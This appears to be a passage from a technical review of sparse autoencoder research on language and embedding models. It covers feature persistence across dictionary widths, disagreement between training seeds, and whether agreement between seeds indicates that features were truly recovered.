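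a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ = (a₁ + λa₂)d₁ + a₂(d₂ − λd₁)

On the right, the child's direction has changed, but both features still fire on exactly the same inputs. For this reason, Theorem 3, which extends the recovery principle to families, guarantees only that an SAE recovers which inputs each feature fires on, not that it recovers the feature's direction.

These simulations favour the theory in some respects. Apart from the families, features fire almost independently, and their strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The widest SAE also has as many latents as planted features, so the simulations don't cover SAEs with more latents than features.

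### Persistence in two embedding models

The tests on real activations use embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector for comparing texts by meaning. Peng and colleagues used Google's gemini-embedding-2, with 3,072 dimensions, and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b, with 4,096. They trained TopK SAEs on the embeddings of about 90 million texts, mostly questions, answers and encyclopedia passages. The dictionary sizes double at each step from 512 to 131,072, and k rises with them from 32 to 128.

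A latent persisted if it had a one-to-one match with a cosine of at least 0.7 in every wider SAE. The last two columns show the results of the same test after retraining only the narrower SAE with k = 128.

| Width | Wider SAEs to match | Gemini | Nemotron | Gemini, k = 128 | Nemotron, k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 8 | 59.2% | 50.6% | 43.2% | 41.0% |
| 4,096 | 5 | 72.6% | 69.4% | 58.7% | 63.6% |
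| 32,768 | 2 | 48.5% | 38.9% | 39.3% | 41.5% |

Matching by activity instead, with a correlation of at least 0.7, gives 59.7% for Gemini and 66.4% for Nemotron at a width of 4,096.

By the formula for random directions, the nearest of 131,072 directions in 3,072 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.09, so chance can't explain these figures. But a threshold of 0.7 is still lenient. A latent halfway between two perpendicular features has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so it would count as persistent even if a wider SAE replaced it with two separate latents. A persistent latent therefore has a similar latent in every wider SAE, but the similar one may match a single feature noticeably better.

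Much of the loss of features as dictionaries grow may come from training randomness. When Peng and colleagues retrained the Gemini SAEs with another seed, 87.0% of latents matched at a width of 4,096 and 54.5% at 32,768. The shares that persisted were only 14 and 6 percentage points lower, respectively, even though a latent had to match in several wider SAEs to count as persistent.

More common latents were also more likely to persist. At widths from 16,384 to 65,536, a randomly chosen persistent latent was more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one about 80% to 92% of the time. The recovery principle predicts this, but so would almost any account of learning, because an SAE trains on more examples of common features.

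The theory also predicts that SAEs trained on different data share the features that are common in both. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on the full collection and on four subsets, including one pair that separated Wikipedia-based datasets from the rest. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched at a cosine of 0.7.

Their baseline was principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions in order of how much the data vary along them. At most 15% of PCA directions matched, and the median was 1%. PCA is an easy baseline to beat because small changes in the data can rotate its directions when several have similar variance. The comparison between seeds is more informative. SAEs trained on identical data with different seeds had a match of only 54.5% at twice this width and 87.0% at a quarter of it, so 59% may be close to the best these SAEs could achieve.

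### Parent features that vanish and return

In feature splitting, a broad latent splits into specific ones as the SAE gets wider. The theory predicts that if this happens, a still wider SAE will recover the broad latent and keep the specific ones.

Peng and colleagues tested this on three hierarchies with known labels: first letters and two-letter prefixes of English words, continents and countries of cities, and ranks in the classification of species. For each category, they chose the latent and activation threshold that detected it best on half the data, then measured F1 on the other half. On average, recovery was best at 65,536 or 131,072 latents for every level of all three hierarchies.

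Words beginning with "a" show the predicted pattern in the Gemini SAEs. The table gives the share of test words on which the best latent for "a" fired.

| Width | k | "ab…" | "ah…" | "ap…" | "as…" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 24% | 100% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 95% | 100% | 93% | 98% |

At 2,048 latents, the SAE had separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as", and the general latent mostly stopped firing on those words. At 131,072 latents, it had both general and specific latents.

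To explain this, Peng and colleagues imagine a "pet" feature that always fires with either "cat" or "dog". An SAE with one latent for these features learns a blend, which they call a molecule, that fires on every pet. With two latents, it learns the molecules "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog", and neither fires on all pets. With three, it can learn "pet", "cat" and "dog" separately.

However, the three-latent version needs two latents active on each pet, while the two-latent version needs only one. A tight limit on active latents can therefore favour molecules even when the SAE has latents to spare. In the sweep, k rose along with width, so either change could have brought the parent back. When Peng and colleagues retrained the narrower SAEs with k = 128, the dip disappeared at the widths they tested. They conclude that too tight a limit on active latents may be the main cause of splitting.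 The return of the "a" latent is therefore weak evidence for an effect of width alone.

The same problem may affect the Einstein latent. In Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 SAEs, L0 rose only from 35 to 44 while the width grew 128-fold. If the wide SAEs had too few active latents, training would have strongly favored compounds. Repeating the meta-SAE test at a higher L0 would show how many of those compounds result from the sparsity setting.

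### How the theorem fits with feature hedging

Theorem 2 seems to conflict with feature hedging, in which a narrow SAE tends to blend correlated features because this lowers its loss. Chanin and colleagues analysed a case where an SAE has one latent for two features. Feature f₁ fires alone in 30% of samples and together with f₂ in another 10%, and f₂ never fires alone. The direction with the lowest loss is about 17 degrees from f₁.

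The theorem's condition on rarity is not met here, because f₁ fires only four times as often as the feature left out and the theorem requires a much larger ratio. The condition on correlation is met, since f₁ must fire without f₂ some minimum share of the time and does so in three-quarters of its firings. The blend is also not a result of bad training, because it is the exact minimum of the loss.

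If f₂ is rarer and everything else is unchanged, the latent blends in less of it. The best direction is about 6 degrees from f₁ when f₂ fires a tenth as often as f₁, and about 2 degrees away when it fires a thirtieth as often. The example also breaks some of the theorem's simplifying assumptions, such as a fixed number of active features, but rarity alone is enough to bring the latent close to f₁. The two results are therefore compatible, since hedging is severe when the missing features are common relative to the one that has a latent, and the theorem applies when they are very rare.

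Most data in this field seem to be on the hedging side. In SynthSAEBench, the features beyond the 4,096 most common add up to about nine firings per sample, while the most common feature fires in 40% of samples, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply at a width of 4,096. The Gemma Scope firing rates that Michaud and colleagues measured correspond to an α below 1, so if real features in language models follow the same pattern, the guarantee doesn't apply there either. Chanin and colleagues expect hedging to be the norm in language models, partly because nearly every feature should correlate somewhat with others.

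The 70% persistence result doesn't settle whether the persistent latents represent clean features. A latent 17 degrees away from a feature has a cosine of 0.96 with it, well above the threshold of 0.7. If a narrow SAE learned a blend that close to a feature and a wider one learned the clean feature, the latent would still count as persistent. A better test would be whether the cosines between matched latents keep rising towards 1 as both SAEs get wider.

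The sparsity condition can fail separately. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* reports 200 training runs of L1 SAEs on 256 planted features in 64 dimensions. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but no run recovered all the features. At matched width, the SAEs had 12 to 28 times as many active latents as active features. Doubling the training time at the best penalty barely improved the match between latents and features. These SAEs reconstructed the input with a dense code, which the theorem excludes by limiting the code to K latents. A TopK SAE with a suitable k can't do this, but it may not reach the required loss, and on real activations nobody knows the lowest possible loss.

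### A growing list without an upper bound

As the Gemini SAEs got wider, the number of persistent latents, which don't depend on one particular width, grew from 303 at a width of 512 to 2,974 at 4,096 and 15,881 at 32,768. If each persistent latent corresponds to a different real feature, the embedding model has at least 15,881 features. That assumption could be wrong, since several SAEs could learn the same blend or compound of features.

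Some of the features on the list also appear in another model. When Peng and colleagues compared the widest Gemini and Nemotron SAEs by activity on the same texts, about 11,000 latents matched at a correlation of 0.7, including latents for mechanical bearings and comments in source code. These latents are probably not just quirks of one model, though both SAEs were trained on almost the same texts.

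The list gives no upper limit on the number of features, N. The recovery principle is designed to work without knowing N, so its predictions barely depend on it. With α = 1.6 and 4,096 latents, T(L) is about 10% larger for 200 million features than for 200,000, so an SAE with 4,096 latents would recover nearly the same common features in both cases.

Evidence of an upper limit on the number of features would be a plateau, where the number of persistent latents stops growing as SAEs get wider. Peng and colleagues' SAEs trained on real activations show no sign of a plateau up to 32,768 latents, and the widest SAE can't be tested because there is no wider one to compare it with. Their simulated SAEs are never wider than the number of planted features, so they don't show whether the number of persistent latents would level off at that known count. A plateau on real activations would also be ambiguous,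 because the training data might contain too few examples of the rarer features for the SAE to learn them.

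## Two seeds, one language model: how much do the dictionaries share?

Peng and colleagues retrained one of their SAEs with a new seed, keeping the data and width the same, and about 45% of its 32,768 latents had no close match in the new dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same language model activations in the same order, so only the random starting weights differed. In their largest comparison, 30% of the latents had a counterpart in the second SAE. Longer training removes some of the differences between seeds, but probably not all.

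### Matching encoders and decoders

Because an SAE's latents come in no particular order, Paulo and Belrose match latents across seeds with the Hungarian algorithm. They could compare either a latent's encoder direction (its row of the encoder matrix) or its decoder direction. The two start out identical but can diverge during training.

Paulo and Belrose therefore run the algorithm twice, once on the encoders and once on the decoders. They call a latent shared if both runs match it to the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

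A threshold of 0.7 is lenient, as in Peng and colleagues' test, but it excludes over 99% of the latents for which the two runs choose different partners. The cosines form a high cluster and a low one. They average 0.72 where the two runs agree on a partner and 0.33 where they disagree. By the formula for random directions, the nearest of 32,768 directions in 768 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.16, so even the poor matches tend to be closer than chance.

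| Source | Activations | Latents | Training text | Seed overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blog post | Pythia-160M, sixth MLP | 32,768 | 8 billion tokens of the Pile | 53% |
| Paper | Pythia-160M, sixth MLP | 32,768 | 8 billion tokens of the Pile | 42% |
| Paper | Llama 3 8B, an MLP | 131,072 | RedPajama V2 | 30% |

The earlier blog post is from EleutherAI, the research group where Paulo and Belrose work. The post and the paper describe the same layer, width, training text and threshold, but neither explains why the overlap is 53% in one and 42% in the other. Both also give average cosines of 0.72 and 0.33, so they may describe the same SAEs, with the overlap counted slightly differently. Either way, exact overlap figures call for some caution.

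The overlap stays low even without one-to-one pairing. When Paulo and Belrose let each latent match its nearest neighbour, even if another latent was already matched to it, the share barely changed.

### Overlap by width, model and architecture

Paulo and Belrose varied one setting at a time on Pythia-160M. Overlap fell when they added latents or let more latents be active at once, and it rose with training time. At 131,072 latents, EleutherAI found that the encoder and decoder matchings disagreed for more than 30% of latents, so those latents had no consistent partner even without a cosine threshold. Matching two SAEs of that size took 8 hours and over 300 gigabytes of memory, so the group could not easily test wider ones.

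Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAEs from different seeds seem to diverge as they get larger. However, they held the amount of training data fixed as the width grew. If an SAE has four times as many latents and the same number active per token, its average latent fires a quarter as often during training. Part of the decline in overlap could therefore come from latents that had too few training examples to converge.

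Overlap was roughly constant across the middle layers of Pythia-160M and lower in the early layers and the last one. When Paulo and Belrose compared models at about the same ratio of latents to dimensions, Llama's SAEs overlapped much less than those of the smaller models. Llama's activation vectors are longer, so the same ratio gives its SAEs more latents, and that alone may explain the gap. SAEs trained on MLPs agreed more than SAEs trained on the residual stream in GPT-2 and SmolLM, another small model, but not in Pythia.

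Overlap also depends on the design of the SAE. On GPT-2, SAEs trained with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. Earlier studies had reported that L1 SAEs on GPT-2 shared over 90% of their latents, though those SAEs were also narrower.

Paulo and Belrose attribute seed dependence to the loss function, which has many local optima where training can stop. They suspect that TopK makes this worse because it is discontinuous, so a tiny change in the input can replace one latent in the top k with another. The more stable design isn't necessarily more accurate. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark, the L1 SAE had the lowest one-to-one score against the planted features.

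### What the unshared latents respond to

Paulo and Belrose tested whether the unshared latents were meaningless, in which case a researcher could discard them. They had a language model write an explanation of each latent from 40 examples. The model then used the explanation to try to distinguish 100 text sequences on which the latent fired from 100 on which it didn't. The average score was 0.72, where guessing would give 0.5. Latents that appeared in more seeds scored higher on average, but many that appeared in only one still scored well.

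One unshared latent responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.87. Its assigned partner in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of only 0.10, responds to characters inside longer words, and its explanation scored 0.56. Paulo and Belrose picked this pair for its contrast, so it illustrates that an SAE trained from one seed can miss an interpretable latent found with another, but not how often that happens.

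They trained seven more SAEs, for a total of nine. The share of latents with no counterpart in any of the other SAEs fell from 58% when there was one other seed to compare against to about 35% when there were eight. A curve that levels off above zero fitted this decline better than one that falls to zero, which suggests that some latents would have no match among a small number of seeds.

If every latent had the same independent 42% chance of a match in each new SAE, only about 1% (0.58⁸) would remain unmatched after eight. So the chance must vary widely, with some latents reappearing almost every time and others almost never. Latents that reappear in all eight SAEs tend to fire most often, and those that reappear in none tend to fire rarely. But many unshared latents fire more often than latents found in every seed.

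Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE's dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space" and not a complete, universal list of the features a model uses. Some researchers had hoped for such a list because it might let them check safety properties, for instance that a model will never lie. A dictionary can't support that kind of guarantee if it leaves out different interpretable latents depending on the seed.

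### Agreement keeps rising after reconstruction settles

Overlap rose with training time in Paulo and Belrose's tests, so they may have stopped training their SAEs too early. Reconstruction error is a poor guide to when to stop, because it can level off long before the dictionary stops improving. Liu (2026), in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained SAEs on a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113. The reconstruction loss levelled off by epoch 20, but MMCS between seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs before levelling off at 0.73.

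Liu compares each score with the MMCS expected from random dictionaries. The calculated baseline is within 0.03% of the measured baseline for dimensions from 128 to 1,024. Agreement between seeds was indistinguishable from this baseline when the reconstruction loss first levelled off. The final score of 0.73 is 2.44 times the baseline, so the baseline is about 0.30.

Liu also varied the width on Pythia-410M, up to ten times the effective number of dimensions in its activations. With enough training, every width reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the random baseline. Before that, the dictionaries had seemed to become unstable beyond a certain width. This supports the idea that undertraining causes part of the decline with width, though these SAEs had at most about 10,000 latents.

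Ratios to the baseline aren't comparable across models, and here the dictionaries with the larger ratio agree less. With a baseline of 0.30, perfect agreement (an MMCS of 1) would be only 3.3 times chance. In Pythia-410M's 1,024 dimensions, the baseline for these widths is around 0.1, so 4.5 times chance is an MMCS of only about 0.5.

A high score early in training can also be misleading. When Liu reset dead latents during training, MMCS jumped to 0.89 at epoch 10 and then fell below the level reached without resets. This is probably because resets point dead latents at badly reconstructed inputs. If two SAEs reconstruct the same inputs badly, their reset latents get similar directions before either SAE has learned much.

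*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports the same delay and adds that agreement on when latents fire lags behind agreement on their directions. Two latents with matching decoder directions may therefore still fire on different inputs.

Training on fresh data seems to increase the overlap between seeds more than repeating the same data. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) compared SAEs with 16,384 latents, using a strict cosine threshold of 0.9 to match them. Overlap between seeds rose to about 20% after training on 200 million activations, but almost no latents matched when the SAEs instead made many passes over 12,288 activations.

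The same experiment included two SAEs that began with identical weights but were trained on the data in different orders. Their overlap started at 100% and fell to 30%, so data order alone can produce large differences. Paulo and Belrose's figures come from runs that shared a data order, so they probably overstate how well fully independent runs would agree. The 30% is higher than the 20% for different seeds, so the starting weights have a lasting effect. Paulo and Belrose learned from the team behind Gemma Scope that every SAE in that collection started from the same seed, which may make its SAEs look more alike than independent ones would.

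*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, reconstruction was already close to the reference at 25 million tokens. The share of latents that passed Paulo and Belrose's test against the reference was 2% at 5 million tokens, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million.

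This experiment varied the amount of data, not the seed. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the matched latents have the same index in both SAEs. This would be very unlikely unless the SAEs had the same starting weights, so SAEs trained from different seeds would probably match less closely.

Undertraining is therefore part of the explanation, but probably not all of it. Paulo and Belrose trained on 8 billion tokens, 16 times as many as Ghosh and colleagues' reference. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 96 seeds on GPT-2, in which the share of latents that almost never reappear fell early in training but levelled off at about 8% by 10 billion tokens.

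### Predicting stability from a single run

Training several SAEs to find the reproducible latents takes a lot of compute. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to identify them from one run. They trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents on the third layer of Pythia-70M, using three seeds and the same data order. They call a latent stable if its decoder direction matches one in both other SAEs with a cosine of at least 0.7, and unstable if it has a match in neither. They exclude latents with a match in only one from the prediction task.

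Stability grew along an S-shaped curve when 64 latents were active at a time. Of the latents that counted as either stable or unstable, 15% were stable after 50 million tokens and 76% after a billion.

Lim and colleagues then measured six properties of each latent, including how often and how strongly it fires and how much worse the reconstruction is without it. Another property is neighbor crowding, the average cosine between a latent's decoder direction and those of its ten nearest neighbors in the same dictionary. They combined all six in a simple classifier and scored it by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random stable latent above a random unstable one. Guessing gives 0.5.

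At a billion tokens, the results for one of the seeds were:

| Active latents (k) | Latents in regular use | Stable share of all latents | AUROC, all six properties | AUROC, firing frequency alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 97% | 64% | 0.868 | 0.606 |
| 128 | 89% | 56% | 0.863 | 0.678 |
| 256 | 21% | 3% | 0.708 | 0.599 |

Averaged over the three seeds at k = 64, the classifier scored 0.869, compared with 0.610 for firing frequency alone. Crowding was the best single predictor, at 0.816.

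Dead latents partly explain the collapse at k = 256, but only about 16% of the live latents were stable. When k is half the number of dimensions, the limit on active latents hardly restricts which dictionaries can reconstruct the data well.

Latents in crowded regions were more likely to be stable. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, because they thought every seed would have to find an isolated direction, while a crowded region would leave more room for alternatives. A crowded latent could pass the test by accident, since the other dictionary has many directions nearby, so they compared when matched latents fire. The median correlation between a latent and its match was 0.90, while the correlation with the second-nearest direction was close to zero. Agreement was highest in the most crowded regions, so accidental matches don't explain the result. Lim and colleagues suggest that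 crowded regions may hold important concepts that need many latents in every run.

The classifier also worked almost as well on larger Pythia models. On GPT-2 it scored 0.41, worse than guessing, but this rose to 0.77 when Lim and colleagues rescaled the six properties to GPT-2's own range. When fitted at 50 million training tokens and applied at a billion, it scored only 0.70, so a researcher can't reliably use it early in training to predict which latents will end up stable.

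### What weight regularization costs

Another approach is to change the training so that the seeds agree more. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a penalty on the squared size of the SAE's weights:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(‖E‖² + ‖W‖²)

E is the encoder matrix and W is the decoder matrix. Every decoder direction also has a fixed length of one, so ‖W‖² is constant and the penalty acts only on the encoder.

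They trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on the same layer of Pythia-70M, using three seeds. By Paulo and Belrose's test, the proportion of live latents that were shared rose from under 2% to about 35%. MMCS between seeds rose from at most 0.32 to about 0.7.

With the penalty, about 90% of the latents collapsed, leaving only 1,699 at k = 40. The shared fraction therefore rose from 2% to 35%, but the number of shared latents rose only from about 330 of 16,384 to about 600 of 1,699. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty mostly selects a smaller dictionary, which would fit Paulo and Belrose's finding that narrower SAEs overlap more. Training an ordinary SAE with about 1,700 latents would test this, but Jedryszek and Crook left that for later work.

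Without the penalty, Jedryszek and Crook's SAEs also had unusually few latents that matched across seeds. Fewer than 10% had a close decoder match, whereas 64% of Lim and colleagues' latents on the same layer had one in both other seeds. Lim and colleagues' SAEs were half as wide, but such a large gap suggests that training differed in other ways too. The penalty might help less in an SAE that is already fairly stable.

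Some of the surviving latents were hard to interpret. Of 300 sampled from the penalized SAE, 115 received no valid explanation, compared with none of 300 from the ordinary one. For latents with a valid explanation, Jedryszek and Crook added the decoder direction to the model's activations and had another language model judge whether the output moved towards the concept in the explanation. The success rate was 13.0% with the penalty and 6.3% without. Counting the latents without a valid explanation as failures would lower the 13.0% to 8.0%.

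*Aligned Training* (2026) ties each latent's encoder more closely to its decoder without using a weight penalty. In an SAE with 65,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B, this raised agreement between seeds throughout training. Song and colleagues report that a one-to-one matching score of about 0.80 between runs is achievable, so agreement doesn't have to be very low.

### Different features or different errors

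An early post, *[Research Update] Sparse Autoencoder features are bimodal*, had already found two clusters when comparing dictionaries of different sizes, one near a cosine of 1 and the other near 0.3. It suggested that the latents in the second cluster could be dead, fitting noise, or real features that the other dictionary had missed, but it had no evidence to choose between these explanations. Paulo and Belrose's interpretable unshared latents can't be dead, but their results don't show whether these latents fit noise or are real features that the other dictionary missed.

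Suppose first that the model has more features than the SAE has latents, and each seed finds a different selection of them. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many turn up in a second catch. If each SAE had drawn 32,768 features at random from the model's full set, an overlap of 42% would imply a full set of about 78,000 features (32,768/0.42). For Llama's MLP, the same calculation gives about 440,000.

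These numbers would answer the question that the size curves couldn't, but they depend on every latent being equally likely to reappear, which the nine-seed result rules out. A more realistic assumption is that there are common features that every seed finds and a very large number of rare ones that each seed finds only occasionally. That would fit the 35% of latents that have no counterpart.

Errors would explain this equally well. A model might have fewer features than the SAE has latents, and each seed might fill its spare latents with different blends or fragments of features. Such a latent would rarely reappear in another seed, just like a real but rare feature. In the population estimate, it would count as an animal that is never caught twice, which would raise the estimate.

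Two seeds can find the same feature and still fail the test, because their latents can deviate from it in different directions. If the deviations are unrelated, each latent needs a cosine of about 0.84 with the feature for the two latents to reach a cosine of 0.7 with each other.

A high interpretability score doesn't show that an unshared latent represents a single feature, because a blend of features can also have a recognizable theme. A researcher could also copy the latent into the other SAE, as Leask and colleagues did with SAEs of different widths, and see whether the reconstruction improves. An improvement would show that the latent carries information the other SAE lacks, but a blend of two missing features would pass this test as easily as a single one.

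Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs trained on different amounts of data converge to the same dictionary if only one dictionary minimizes the loss and training finds it. Persistent disagreement between seeds suggests that at least one of these conditions fails, but doesn't show which. If several dictionaries tie for the lowest loss, both seeds may have produced one of them. If training gets stuck, at least one seed has produced a dictionary with a higher loss. Even the dictionary with the lowest loss may contain blends of features, because feature hedging lowers the loss.

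## Does agreement between seeds show that the features are right?

On a real model, researchers can measure how well two seeds agree, but not whether either has recovered the true features. Song and colleagues measured both on planted data, and argue that agreement can stand in for recovery when the true features are unknown. Their experiments only partly support this.

They use the one-to-one matching score to measure both recovery, by comparing a learned dictionary with the planted features, and agreement, by comparing two learned dictionaries.

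### The matched test

The basic test has 50,000 samples and 16 planted features in 8 dimensions. In each sample, three random features fire with normally distributed strengths. Song and colleagues trained TopK and standard L1 SAEs with 16 latents from five seeds, and gave the TopK SAEs the correct k of 3. Recovery was 0.97 for the TopK SAEs and 0.63 for the standard SAEs. In both designs, agreement between seeds followed recovery during training and ended at a similar value.

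This is expected for the TopK SAEs. If two latents each have a cosine of c with the same feature and their errors are unrelated, their cosine with each other is about c², which is 0.94 here. The standard SAE's result is less informative, because random dictionaries would score about as well, both against the planted features and against each other. The test therefore covers only a near-complete success and a near-complete failure, and doesn't show how well agreement tracks recovery in between. Choi and colleagues examine the correlation between agreement and recovery on far larger sets of planted features.

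### Why a unique dictionary would make seeds agree

Song and colleagues base their argument on a theorem by Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* It uses the spark condition. A dictionary W meets this condition at sparsity k if two different codes with at most k active entries never produce the same vector:

Wf = Wf′ implies f = f′

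This is the same as requiring any 2k of the dictionary's directions to be linearly independent, so the space must have at least 2k dimensions. In the matched test, 2k is 6, and random directions in 8 dimensions meet the condition with probability one.

Hillar and Sommer's result is much like Peng and colleagues' Theorem 1. If the planted dictionary meets the condition and the samples are varied enough, any dictionary of the same size that reproduces every sample exactly, with at most k active directions for each, must be the planted one, apart from the order, length and sign of its directions. Two SAEs that satisfy these premises have both learned the planted features, so they must agree with each other.

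The case k = 3 shows the main idea of the proof. All the samples in which the same three features fire lie in one three-dimensional subspace. Each of these samples must also be a combination of three directions from the rival dictionary, which contains a limited number of triples. With enough samples, three linearly independent ones must be combinations of the same triple, so that triple spans the same subspace as the three planted features. This holds for every triple of planted features. If two triples of planted features share exactly one feature, their subspaces meet only along that feature's line, and the rest of the proof shows that the rival dictionary must have a direction on that line.

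There are 560 ways to choose three features from 16. If each sample's three features are chosen at random, Hillar and Sommer's bound shows that about 45,000 samples are enough for uniqueness with at least 95% probability. The matched test had 50,000 samples.

### Where real training departs from the theorem

An SAE cannot satisfy the premise of zero error on such data. Latent i can measure feature i's strength correctly, whatever else fires, only if its encoder row is perpendicular to every other feature's direction, because otherwise its reading would change with the strength of those features. All the features can have such a row only if their directions are linearly independent, which is impossible with more features than dimensions. O'Neill and colleagues proved this limit on simple encoders.

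Garfinkle and Hillar (2016) proved in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* that, at the correct width, the errors in the directions are at most proportional to the reconstruction error. But their result assumes a limit on the error for every sample, whereas SAE training minimizes the average error.

The limit of k active directions is also essential. TopK enforces this limit, but an L1 penalty does not. An L1 SAE can therefore reconstruct its data with a dense code and still miss the planted features, as in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*. Even with TopK, nobody knows the right k for a language model, and the number of active features probably varies from token to token.

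The amount of data required is also a problem. With 80 features and 8 active, there are about 29 billion possible combinations. Hillar and Sommer's random version of the theorem uses at least nine samples of each combination, or about 260 billion samples in total. With 16,384 features and 20 active, there are about 10⁶⁶ combinations. These amounts are sufficient but may not be necessary. Garfinkle and Hillar show that as few combinations as there are features can be enough.

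Finally, the theorem assumes the correct width. Garfinkle and Hillar allow some surplus directions, but the guarantee weakens quickly as their number grows. In the best case, a dictionary of 100 directions for 80 planted features must contain at least 60 of the features, up to a small error. With 160 directions, there is no guarantee. A dictionary that is too small can't meet the theorem's premises because it can't keep the error small on every sample.

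### SAEs that are too wide or too narrow

Song and colleagues tested both kinds of wrong width, with eight active features per sample:

| Planted features | Latents | Recovery | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 160 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 800 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

The wide SAE recovers the features well, but its seeds agree much less. Song and colleagues attribute this to selection ambiguity, meaning that the SAE learns several good versions of a feature and different seeds learn different versions. In a similar run with 40 planted features and 160 latents, far more than 40 latents were each close to a planted feature.

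Duplicates lower agreement between seeds only if they are inexact or unevenly distributed. If each seed learned every feature exactly twice, the two dictionaries would match perfectly. But if one seed has three copies of feature A and one of feature B, and the other has one copy of A and three of B, two latents in each dictionary are left without a proper partner.

With 160 latents and 80 features, recovery also counts only the 80 latents paired with a feature, while agreement counts all 160. If the paired latents agree across seeds at 0.95², or about 0.90, and the other 80 agree at only 0.64 on average, overall agreement is 0.77. The paired latents could therefore be nearly identical in the two dictionaries.

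In the narrow case, the recovery score overstates how well the features were recovered. Song and colleagues ran a follow-up with the same sizes in 20 dimensions, where recovery was 0.74 and agreement was 0.62. A random direction in that space typically has an absolute cosine of about 0.67 with the nearest of 800 others, so 0.74 is only a little above chance. Agreement between two random dictionaries of 80 directions would be roughly 0.5.

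The same follow-up shows that agreement can rise without recovery improving. Song and colleagues divided the 800 features into equal clusters and drew each sample's eight active features from a single cluster.

| Clusters | Features per cluster | Recovery | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 0.742 | 0.621 |
| 10 | 80 | 0.747 | 0.634 |
| 50 | 16 | 0.740 | 0.651 |
| 100 | 8 | 0.746 | 0.665 |

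With 100 clusters, all eight features of a cluster fire together whenever the cluster is active. If their strengths are normally distributed, as in the matched test, many other sets of eight directions would generate statistically identical data, so no method could identify the planted set. Yet the seeds agreed most in this setting.

### Local redundancy and rare features

In language, a few concepts are common and most are rare. To imitate this, Song and colleagues gave ten clusters of 80 features different frequencies, with the probability pᵢ of the ith cluster proportional to 1/i^α. They trained SAEs with 80 latents, matched the latents to the planted features, and counted how many went to each cluster. The number Dᵢ roughly followed a power law:

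Dᵢ = L × pᵢ^β / Σⱼ pⱼ^β

Here L is the width, and β was between 1.26 and 1.46 depending on α. Because β is above 1, common clusters get more than their proportional share of latents.

Song and colleagues then define a cluster's local redundancy as Rᵢ = Dᵢ/d, where d is the number of features in the cluster. A cluster has about as many latents as features when R is near 1, fewer when R is below 1, and more when R is above 1. One SAE can contain all three kinds of cluster. Song and colleagues predict that features in common clusters will reproduce across seeds, while those in rare clusters will reproduce poorly or not at all.

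The ten-cluster test supports only part of this. With α = 1, the formula gives the most common cluster about 36 latents for its 80 features, so R is 0.45, and gives the rarest cluster one or two. No cluster can have an R above 1 because there are only 80 latents in total. Common clusters were recovered better, but every cluster had fewer latents than features.

A larger simulation has 50,000 clusters of eight features each, including a long tail of very rare clusters. Song and colleagues trained SAEs of four widths and compared how often each latent fires with how well it matches its partner in another seed. The last column below shows an estimate of how many clusters have at least as many latents as features, based on extending their power law to this simulation with β = 1.4.

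| Width | Link between frequency and agreement | Clusters with R of 1 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | weak | 0 |
| 160 | weak, but slightly clearer | about 3 |
| 1,000 | moderately strong | about 20 |
| 10,000 | strong over a wide range | about 130 |

The trend goes in the predicted direction, since more clusters have enough latents as the SAE gets wider. But by the same estimate, the most common cluster at a width of 10,000 has over 90 latents for each feature. Surplus latents lowered agreement in the earlier test, so this cluster's latents should agree poorly between seeds. Instead, the most frequently active latents agreed best.

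A simpler explanation is that the SAE sees more training examples of common features. This simulation used only 100,000 samples, an average of two per cluster, so most clusters were probably too rare for the SAE to learn at any width. The number of training examples could also explain the same pattern on Pythia-160M, where matched latents that fired fewer than 2.4 times per million tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for the most active group.

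### An average of 0.80 and a share of 30%

On Pythia-160M, the best TopK SAEs had an agreement score of 0.82 across three seeds, with 16,384 latents and 500 million training tokens. On Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents and two seeds, the best score was 0.79. Both scores are far above chance. Song and colleagues tried several sparsity settings for each design and reported the one with the highest agreement, so 0.80 is achievable but not typical.

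This seems to contradict the 30% overlap that Paulo and Belrose found on Llama 3 8B. But an average cosine and a share above a threshold are different measurements. These three made-up dictionaries all have an average of 0.80:

| Cosines between matched latents | Average | Share at 0.7 or above |
|---|---|---|
| all 0.80 | 0.80 | 100% |
| 75% at 1.0, 25% at 0.2 | 0.80 | 75% |
| one third at 1.0, the rest just below 0.7 | 0.80 | 33% |

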